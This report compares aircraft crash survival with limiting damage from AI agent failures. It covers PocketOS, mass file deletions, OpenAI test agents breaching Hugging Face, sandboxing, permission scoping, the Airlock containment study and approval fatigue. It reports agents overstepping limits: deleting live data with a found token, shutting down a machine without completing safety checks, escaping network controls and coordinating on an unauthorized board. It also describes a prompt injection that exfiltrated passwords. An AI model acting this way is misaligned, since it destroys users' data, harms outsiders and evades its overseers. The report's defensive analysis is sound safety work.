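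It is much harder to say how many lives those seconds have saved. The Space Foundation's *Fire-Resistant Aircraft Seats* estimates that the cushions save 20 to 25 a year. For comparison, fire and smoke killed 131 people in the NTSB's 26 serious accidents, or about seven a year. The estimate is more plausible if it includes the many foreign airlines that also use the cushions, since the European Transport Safety Council put deaths from fire in survivable accidents at 270 a year worldwide. The best evidence for crash-resistant fuel tanks still comes from military helicopters.

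The dispute over the seats also shows how prevention can reduce the value of protection. In 2002 the FAA proposed putting 16 g seats in new and existing airliners, at a cost of $519 million. Boeing objected that the FAA was ignoring the falling accident rate. It also accused the agency of counting some lives twice, because other safety programs were already preventing several kinds of crash in which the seats were supposed to save people.

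The FAA's final rule, *Improved Seats in Air Carrier Transport Category Airplanes* (2005), dropped the requirement for existing aircraft, largely because airlines had retired so many old ones after September 11. For new aircraft, the FAA estimated benefits of $78.9 million and costs of $34.7 million. It replied to Boeing that survivable crashes would still happen, that no later regulation would have directly changed the outcome of the crashes it analyzed, and that the benefits exceeded the costs whichever past accident rate it used.

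Boeing's first objection looks stronger in hindsight. The seats save lives only when aircraft crash, so their benefits shrink as crashes become rarer. On the FAA's figures, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits if the rate of relevant crashes fell more than 56 percent below its 1984–1998 level. The rate of serious US accidents was 75 percent lower from 2001 to 2017 than from 1983 to 2000. If the crashes in which stronger seats matter declined at a similar pace, the rule may have cost more than the FAA's estimate of its benefits. The seats could still be worthwhile, since an airliner flies for decades and one crash can change the calculation.

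### Recent crashes

Airline accidents since 2024 include some of the best and worst outcomes for the people aboard. On January 2, 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport hit a coast guard aircraft on the runway. All 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it. On February 17, 2025, a regional jet flying for Delta landed hard in Toronto, lost a wing, caught fire and came to rest upside down. All 80 people aboard survived, many of whom were left hanging from their seat belts.

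On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed with its wheels up at Muan, South Korea, slid off the end of the runway and hit an embankment containing concrete. Of the 181 people aboard, 179 died. On June 12, 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost thrust just after takeoff from Ahmedabad and hit buildings, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard. The 787 is new enough that US rules required 16 g seats from the start, but the crash was far too violent for them to make much difference.

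The aircraft at Haneda and Toronto had room to slide, while the one at Muan stopped almost at once when it hit the embankment. The airport's layout therefore mattered as much as anything inside the cabin. A clear area beyond the runway would have given the Jeju Air passengers a much better chance of survival without any change to the aircraft.

In the United States, no airline passengers died in seven of the ten years to 2020, according to the NTSB's *U.S. Civil Aviation Fatalities and Flight Activity Decreased in 2020* (2021). On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Worldwide, airline accidents fell in 2025 but deaths rose, according to figures from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Fatal crashes are so rare that a single crash with no survivors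 can raise the year's death toll even when the number of accidents falls.

Crashworthiness also protects only the people inside the aircraft. The crash of Air India flight 171 killed 19 people on the ground. In the collision at Haneda, five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died, and only preventing it could have protected everyone on both aircraft.

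## What has decided how much damage AI agents did when they failed?

When agents have deleted data, the lasting damage has depended mostly on whether a recent copy survived somewhere the agents could not reach. In July 2026, when agents attacked another company, the damage also depended a lot on how soon somebody understood what they were doing.

Investigators who study crash survival take the crash as given and ask what happened to the people on board. For an AI agent's failure, the matching questions are what the agent could reach, how fast it acted, what survived and what recovery required. The answers are less reliable than the NTSB's findings on crashes because most come from people who lost data, news stories about their posts, or companies with reputations to protect.

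### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the service. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and a single tool call deleted it in nine seconds.

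Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless someone requested them, but they did not stop it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details from the chatbot. That seems right, because a model writes such an explanation after it acts, and the explanation may not match the actual cause.

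The loss looked much worse at first because Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, and its documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

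Railway then recovered everything. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters, even for customers who have not set up backups. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and the data came back two days after the deletion. The lasting harm was therefore disruption, manual work and any cleanup of the rebuilt records. But the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". A tally based on such entries would overstate the severity of this incident.

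Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. They agree that this token could reach everything in the account and that the deletion took effect at once. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but the API the agent used did not. Railway says it has since added the same delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented by the time the data was restored.

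Other Railway customers could not count on the kind of recovery that saved PocketOS, which depended on a snapshot its founder didn't know about. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS failure, one customer lost a volume through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread does not establish whether an agent was responsible. Another customer later lost data to a command inside a database and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. Staff answered in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two cases were very different, because the snapshot that saved PocketOS protects against the deletion of a whole volume.

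### Copies within the agent's reach

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer's post is the only source for the story, and Reddit no longer shows it, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

The developer was repairing software that analyzes past stock option prices. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh involved refreshing a test copy of the project. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own to clear out the old copy first.

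That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them in the old copy, according to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The script deleted about 540 files a second, and it had finished by the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

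The deletions also damaged the project's Git history, the record of past versions that programmers use to undo mistakes. Only the list of file names survived, without the stored contents. As at PocketOS, the copies needed for recovery were in the same place as the originals, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. None of the reports gives the cost of recovery. A sandbox might have kept the script out of the live project, but Claude Code's built-in one does not run on Windows without an added Linux system.

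Redirected folders also feature in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a complaint about OpenAI's coding agent. The user describes losing about 240 gigabytes outside the project folder after setting up the computer to keep personal folders on a second drive. This too is only the user's account. Both cases suggest that folders can look separate on the screen without limiting what an agent can reach.

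The outcome was much better for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes on constitutional law and the entire current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, which relies on Baude's account from November 2026, reports that the files later came back through Dropbox, an online storage service. The error was at least as bad as many that permanently destroyed people's work, but it did little lasting harm because Dropbox still had the files.

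A backup can also restore only part of what an agent deletes. In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without approval. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, which is based on the developer's Reddit post, the agent gave the live database to a tool that needs a disposable one. The tool wiped the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated plan.

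Within ten minutes the site had lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 product entries. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed two entirely because the old plan did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and data kept elsewhere, but still had to rebuild part of the site and fill in missing content.

### The lost television season

In October 2026, the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, lost its finished edit a few weeks before its November 22 premiere. According to unnamed sources cited by the newspaper Aftonbladet, the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and the agent deleted the edit (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The newspaper estimated that hundreds of days of work disappeared (Euronews, 2026, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season*).

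The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Its investigation blamed human error at the production company (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 has an interest in calming the story, but it gave its conclusion on the record, while the claim about an agent comes from unnamed people. The sources also don't describe the agent's task or how long the deletion took. On this evidence, the case should not count as an agent failure.

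The TV4 case is still informative about severity. TV4's program director said the big problem was a backup that had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again, and the broadcaster moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have helped whatever the cause, as padding in a cockpit does in a crash.

The surviving footage also shows why the age and type of a copy matter. A victim permanently loses roughly the work done since the last surviving copy was made. The television editors lost the entire edit, and PocketOS would have lost three months of bookings if Railway had not found a newer copy.

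### When agents reach outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems. CyberScoop reports that the model that did most of this was for internal research only and that OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent.

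In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis that revealed the scale of the incident. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to find a way past the test.

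OpenAI had chances to stop this earlier. According to the published findings summarized in *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), monitoring flagged the agents' activity, but nobody grasped its significance and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the place where the agents had been communicating. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, where the attack on Hugging Face took shape.

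Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to the police and disclosed it publicly on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered unusual activity by the models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Both accounts can be true if OpenAI noticed the unusual activity before learning that the models were attacking Hugging Face.

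*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal passwords and keys, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users, which would have spread the harm much further. Dubach notes that this does not prove the agents were unable to change software. There may also be more victims, since the AI Incident Database includes a news report that the agents compromised a customer of a second technology company. None of these outsiders had agreed to the risk of the tests OpenAI chose to run.

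People had more time to stop this attack than they had in the deletions, such as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds and left no time for anyone to step in. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, an average of two or three a minute, so people had days to stop the attack once they understood it. A backup would not have helped much, because restoring a database does not take back what an intruder has already copied.

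The failed first attempt to stop the agents fits a pattern that Zhan and colleagues measured in a much smaller system. They built a smart-home service in which one AI component wrote a schedule for household devices and an assistant acted on it. They then put an error in the schedule and raised an alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began using the faulty version. By then, in a typical run, the error had spread to 15 of 81 tasks and seven wrong commands had gone to a lamp. Without intervention, another 13 wrong commands followed. Blocking the faulty schedule at that point prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it.

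The experiment involved a desk lamp, and the researchers chose the setup to demonstrate their own containment system. Still, it shows in isolation, as the Hugging Face incident could not, that stopping the source of an error may not help the agents that already have it.

### Failures that nobody reports

These cases cannot establish a failure rate because they come from an unknown number of failures in an unknown number of tasks. In aviation, the NTSB also counts accidents in which nobody dies, and it can divide the total by flight hours.

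Contained failures are especially likely to be missing from public reports. If an agent deletes a folder and its owner restores it a minute later, the owner has little reason to write about it. Suppose agents wrongly delete data 1,000 times, and a good backup exists in 950 of those cases. If 1 percent of the people who recover their data post about it, and half of the people who permanently lose theirs do, the public would hear of about 10 recoveries and 25 permanent losses. Backups would appear to work less than a third of the time, when they actually worked 95 percent of the time.

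Some severe failures probably stay hidden too, because a company that harms only itself can keep quiet. The victim of the Hugging Face attack disclosed it publicly before OpenAI did.

The cases that become public tend to have a striking number or an apology from the chatbot. Gil lists several others, including a Brazilian developer who said in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a live database, and an investor who said the same model had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. In another case, Claude wiped a 700-gigabyte home directory while its user was testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes of what made it so damaging, but they can't establish how common it is or whether one company's agents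 fail more often than another's.

### Factors that recur

The same few conditions turn up across incidents with very different causes. An asterisk marks an incident that rests only on the user's account.

| Factor | Effect on severity | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A recent copy out of the agent's reach | Limits the loss to work done since the copy | Present: PocketOS, Baude's notes\*, and in part the personal website\*. Missing: the 48,218 files\*, the television edit (probably not an agent) |
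| Access wider than the task needs | Lets an error in a minor job destroy something important | PocketOS, the personal website\* |
| A hidden link between test and live data | Carries an error from a disposable copy to the original | The 48,218 files\* |
| Deletion with no delay | Leaves no time to notice and cancel | PocketOS, the 48,218 files\* |
| An alarm that nobody understands | Lets the damage continue after the first warning | Hugging Face |
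| Spread to other agents | Keeps the failure going after someone stops the first agents | Hugging Face |
| A route to outside systems | Exposes people who never agreed to the risk | Hugging Face |
| Other people's reliance on the data | Adds disruption even if the data come back | PocketOS, the television edit |

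## How can an agent be kept apart from what it could damage?

Each of the five CREEP elements has a counterpart in the design of AI agents, but some of the matches are loose.

| Element | In an aircraft | Nearest counterpart for an agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A shell that preserves livable space around the occupants | A sandbox around the agent | Loose: the cabin surrounds the people at risk, the sandbox surrounds the hazard |
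| Restraint | Belts and seats that hold people in place | Permissions that limit each tool call | Loose: a belt holds the potential victim, a permission holds back the agent |
| Environment | Hard objects that a strapped-in person could hit | Passwords, live data and other systems within the agent's reach | Close: in both cases designers move the danger out of reach |
| Energy absorption | Parts that crush so that people stop over a longer distance | Spending caps, limits on speed, delays before a deletion takes effect | Loose: slower damage is not always smaller damage |
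| Post-crash factors | Fire, smoke, exits and rescue | Stopping the agent, halting the spread to other agents, restoring data | Fairly close: a quick response limits the harm in both |

The most misleading comparison is between an agent's container and an aircraft cabin. A sandbox is more like the fireproof wall around an engine. It can protect what is outside it, but not files that the agent's owner has put inside.

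Energy absorption is also a loose analogy because spreading a blow over more time reduces the harm to a body, while 48,000 deletions destroy the same files whether they take two minutes or two days. Slowing an agent down therefore helps only if somebody notices and stops it.

Environment is the closest match. Software engineers have more freedom here than aircraft designers, who have to put fuel near passengers. A company can often keep its customer records somewhere its agent cannot reach.

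### Limiting what an agent can reach

A language model only produces text. To delete a file, it writes a request for a tool call, and an ordinary program called the harness carries out the request. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that controls belong between the request and its execution, because nobody can predict a model's decisions well enough to rely on it to enforce its own limits.

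Training can make harmful actions by an agent much rarer, but it doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic reports that in a test of prompt injection, about 0.1 percent of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. The success rate rose to 5 or 6 percent when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. Training also helps little when the harmful instruction comes from a trusted person. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. Limits on file access and network traffic would have prevented this regardless of who seemed to give the instruction.

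Microsoft came to a similar view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud services. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes several early failures that involved no attacker. When the agent had no tool for reading images, it uploaded a test screenshot to a free image-reading website. When its login expired, it arranged a new one itself instead of waiting for the harness to supply one. It also found a customer's password during an investigation and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it.

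Microsoft's engineers responded by running the harness separately from the code the agent writes. If both run on the same machine, the agent can read or change the harness, the program meant to control it. Each agent's code now runs in its own small virtual machine.

Other designs use lighter barriers. In a process sandbox, the operating system restricts a program and anything it starts. The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lets Claude Code change files only in the current project folder. A container gives the agent's code its own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs on the machine. A virtual machine works like a separate computer with its own kernel, and the hardware helps enforce the boundary. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers for this reason.

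File permissions limit the damage an agent can do inside the barrier. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can have read-only access to a folder, full access, or permission to change files but not delete them. Before allowing access, the software has to follow any link to its real destination. Otherwise a folder that appears to be inside the permitted area can lead outside it, as the redirected folders did when 48,218 files were deleted.

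Network limits block outgoing traffic except to approved addresses. These limits and the file limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out any private file it can read, while an agent with open file access could break out of the sandbox and get onto the network.

Passwords are harder to keep away from an agent, because it has to log in to the systems it works on. Microsoft lets the agent use a credential without holding it. The agent's tools receive a placeholder, which is worthless by itself. When a tool sends a request, a proxy (a program that all outgoing traffic passes through) checks it and adds the real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. This doesn't cover passwords that appear in data, such as a log file. In August 2026 Microsoft was still testing a filter for those.

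Engineers can also restrict what each tool can do. A tool that can only read a database cannot delete it, whatever the model outputs. AWS's system also leaves forbidden tools off the list that the model receives.

All of these limits work only if the agent has no way around them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox's protection is incomplete if the agent can use even one helper tool that runs outside the sandbox.

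### Access for a job or for a task

Companies usually give an employee all the access their job might require, and many do the same for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the access its current task requires. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) adds that every run should have its own short-lived credentials. If agents share an administrator login, investigators cannot reliably tell which agent did what.

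Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested permission limits on 600 sample tasks from an invented company. The company had 15 kinds of permission, each weighted from one to three by risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed removed 84.4 percent.

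But the small model also withheld a necessary permission in 21 percent of the 100 test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan set a 10 percent limit for a system that companies could realistically use. The 84.4 percent includes these wrongly withheld permissions, so it overstates the benefit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission in 11 percent of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42 percent, compared with 23 percent for the small model at similar settings.

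### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different barrier for each of its three main agent products.

| | Claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| What the agent can reach | Files in the current session and any services the user connects | Files on the machine to read, the project folder to change, no network by default | Folders the user shares and any services the user connects |
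| What the user must judge | No commands | Whether to allow a command outside the sandbox | Which folders to share, but no commands |
| Loss of usefulness | No access to the user's own files, no lasting workspace | Interruptions when the agent needs an exception | Slower start, no exceptions for individual commands |

Claude.ai poses the least danger to the user's files because its code never runs on the user's machine, but this also means it can't reorganize a folder or test a program there.

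Claude Code needs that access, and most of its users are developers who can understand the commands it wants to run. At first it asked permission for every command and file change. The sandbox reduced these requests by 84 percent because the agent no longer had to ask about actions inside it. But the harness can still run a command outside the sandbox if the user approves, so one careless approval can bypass that protection.

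Anthropic did not expect Cowork's users to judge commands, so it ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, a barrier that users could not waive for individual commands. In the first version, the harness also ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness out and left the agent's code inside. It also moved out locally installed tools, because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Those tools now have the same access as other installed software, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

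An agent behind a stronger barrier can still do more damage if it has access to more files. Someone who gives Cowork full access to all their documents could lose more than a developer whose sandboxed Claude Code can change only one small project.

### A worked example

Suppose an online retailer has an agent that answers customers' messages. It can issue refunds, read and edit the order database, look up customers and send email. The login it uses to look up customers also gives it access to the warehouse system, which it never needs. The retailer estimates the most that each kind of access could cost in one day, assuming staff would notice a problem by the next morning.

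| Access | Worst case in a day | No limits | Refund cap | Plus read-only orders | Plus separate credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Empties the refund account | $300,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Order database | Deletes every open order | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Customer lookup | Leaks 50,000 records at $10 each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $4,000 |
| Warehouse system | Stops all shipping | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
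| Email | Sends every customer a false offer | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,850,000** | **$1,560,000** | **$1,160,000** | **$64,000** |

The retailer limits the agent to $500 per refund, the figure AWS uses in its example, and to 20 refunds a day, so the agent can refund at most $10,000 a day. The $500 limit alone would not change the worst case, because 600 refunds of that size would still empty the account. AWS's policy language, Cedar, checks each request without keeping a running total, so another system has to count the refunds.

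Even a simple cap needs checking. In an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated rule allows refunds of $500 or less, but the policy meant to enforce it allows only refunds below $500. That mistake is harmless, but one that allowed refunds above the limit could be expensive.

With read-only access, the agent can't damage the order database. Separate credentials keep it out of the warehouse and limit each conversation to one customer's record. At 400 conversations a day, it could leak at most 400 records, worth $4,000. This step saves the most, and more than half of the saving comes from blocking access to a system the agent never needed.

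The read-only step works here because the order database has its own login. If the shared login had also opened that database, making the tool read-only would not have protected it, because the agent could have used the login directly.

Together the measures cut the worst-case damage by about 97 percent, but staff now have to handle every refund over $500 and every change to an order. Most of the remaining damage would come from email, so the retailer might next restrict the agent to approved templates.

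The estimate measures only the worst case, and the cap wouldn't stop a mistaken $40 refund, which may be a far more common failure. The estimate also leaves out any access the retailer doesn't know about. At PocketOS, a table like this would probably have shown no loss for the token that deleted the database.

### When bad data spreads between agents

Permissions cannot stop an error that spreads through shared data. If one agent writes the wrong delivery date in a calendar, another can read it and book a truck for the wrong day without exceeding its permissions. In the desk-lamp experiment, Zhan and colleagues found that blocking the faulty schedule did not help once the assistant had read it. They built Airlock to address this.

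Airlock routes all of an agent's messages, shared data and outside actions through a control program on the agent's machine. The program records which agents received which data. It also prevents agents from passing on more permission than they have when they delegate a task. When an alert identifies bad data, Airlock uses the record to find every agent that has since used the data and everything those agents produced.

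Airlock can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every affected agent and holds its output. The "optimized cut" blocks only the routes the bad data could take to an action the operator has chosen to protect, such as a command to a device.

To find those routes, Airlock draws a map of the steps that running agents could take next. Each possible block has a cost, based on an estimate of how much healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock looks for the cheapest set of blocks that leaves no path from the bad data to a protected action. It counts a block only if the block can take effect in time:

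**current time + 0.05 seconds + control delay < earliest time the action could happen**

Airlock's default control delay is 0.4 seconds, so a block counts as effective only against actions more than 0.45 seconds away. Because new messages may still be moving between agents while Airlock works, it places temporary holds where necessary and releases them only after every machine has confirmed its blocks and sent its records.

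Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls built into A2A, Google's system for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In each run below, a fault entered a workflow shared by several agents. A run counted as contained if no faulty protected action happened after the alert.

| Response | Runs contained | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
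|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

In a matched comparison, the two Airlock methods, quarantine and the optimized cut, kept similar amounts of work. When the affected agents kept creating new tasks that spread the error, both methods contained the error in all ten runs, but quarantine kept 54 percent of the healthy work and the optimized cut kept all of it.

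The workers in these comparisons followed fixed scripts. The researchers also ran 161 trials with language models, in which agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Whenever the researchers planted a false booking, the model that read it treated it as true. With Airlock running, no wrong lamp command or room announcement went out after the alert. When the error reached the agent that planned for all the rooms, quarantine stopped an assistant from answering questions about the schedule. Under the optimized cut, the assistant still answered five of six questions correctly.

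The optimized cut protects only what the operator has marked. In the desk-lamp experiment, it stopped the incorrect lamp commands after a late alert. But the assistant went on to give about 33 answers based on the faulty schedule, because the researchers had not marked its replies for protection.

Airlock also depends on an alert that correctly identifies the source of the trouble. It cannot undo actions taken before the alert or repair what an agent has stored in memory, and its design assumes that agents don't try to evade it. The prototype's performance starts to degrade beyond about ten agents. In stress tests with 63 agents, records arrived up to 91 seconds late and Airlock contained only one of 22 runs. The attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents and an unauthorized message board, so these results provide little evidence about whether Airlock could have contained it.

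### Limits and costs

An agent has to communicate with something, and every permitted channel carries some risk. Claude Cowork, for example, has to reach Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company reported that hidden instructions in a shared file could lead Claude to upload other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there, and added a check that each request belongs to the user's own session.

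The virtual machine had worked as intended, but a filter Anthropic had written itself failed. The company noticed the same pattern across its products, with flaws in its own additions but not in the standard barriers. In three other cases, code in a downloaded project could run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The lesson was to treat everything in a project as untrusted until the user agrees.

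One company's incidents are limited evidence, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Attackers have spent years testing widely used virtual machines and much less time on a filter that only one company uses. Custom parts are still hard to avoid. Anthropic fixed the leak with another program of its own, which has to run inside the virtual machine to identify which requests come from the user's session. This placement is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's principle of keeping controls where the agent can't reach them.

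Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for monitoring it. Many companies use software that checks employees' computers for signs of an attack, but this software can't inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, but they lose live monitoring. The helicopter seats that protect the spine in a crash but slow escape underwater involve a similar trade-off.

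A limit is also useless if nobody turns it on. Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent lists three settings for outgoing network traffic. The default is "unrestricted", which Microsoft recommends only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. Customers may struggle to judge how strong a barrier is. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes, but complained that such products rarely come with enough documentation for people to know how far to trust them.

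Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the central challenge as finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. That sandbox will differ between tasks, which is one reason Noyan's small model withheld permissions that some tasks needed.

Separation helps least when an agent misuses access it needs. In another Microsoft failure, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut down a machine anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe. It had valid access and used a permitted route. Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, blocks deletions, and requires a person to approve every other change.

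## Can an agent's failure be stopped in time and undone?

When an agent misuses access it needs, the damage depends on how soon someone stops it and how much of its work they can reverse.

### Buying time

Some software controls delay the point at which an agent's damage becomes irreversible, so that people have a chance to step in. Similarly, an aircraft structure that crumples in a crash makes the stop take longer.

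The damage an agent does before people stop it is roughly its speed multiplied by the time they take to notice and respond. If the script that wiped 48,218 files had been limited to ten deletions a minute, an owner who stepped in after five minutes would have lost 50 files, and one who slept for ten hours before stepping in would have lost 6,000.

A spending cap limits losses even when nobody is watching, but only until it resets. The online retailer in the earlier example limits its agent to $10,000 of refunds a day, so an error that nobody notices for 30 days could still empty the $300,000 refund account.

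A delay before deletion protects all of the data until the delay ends. At PocketOS, the agent deleted data on a Friday, and the loss was obvious by Saturday. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered that deletion, the founder could have cancelled it until Sunday. Staged release is also a kind of delay. An agent might change prices for 1 percent of customers and wait an hour before changing the rest, so a mistake affects few people while staff have time to catch it.

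Delays also hold up legitimate work, so companies want them to be short, but people and agents can take a long time to notice an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through a run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but none of the responses removed the faulty information.

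Claude labeled this study's data, and the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents caught in time. The study still suggests that a delay helps little without a good way to notice errors and someone ready to act on the warning.

### Asking for approval

People approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. This weakens human approval, which should be the strongest safeguard because the agent can't act without it. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of its requests and showed signs of fatigue within weeks of the product's launch.

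If 93 percent of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 93 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which puts the approval rate at 97 percent, describes a more direct test. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

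The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own data may be more careful. But other evidence also points to inattention. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among reviewers of agent-written code whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 percent became more likely to approve.

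Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of approval requests by 84 percent, which should leave people with more attention for each one. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so having fewer requests is probably not enough.

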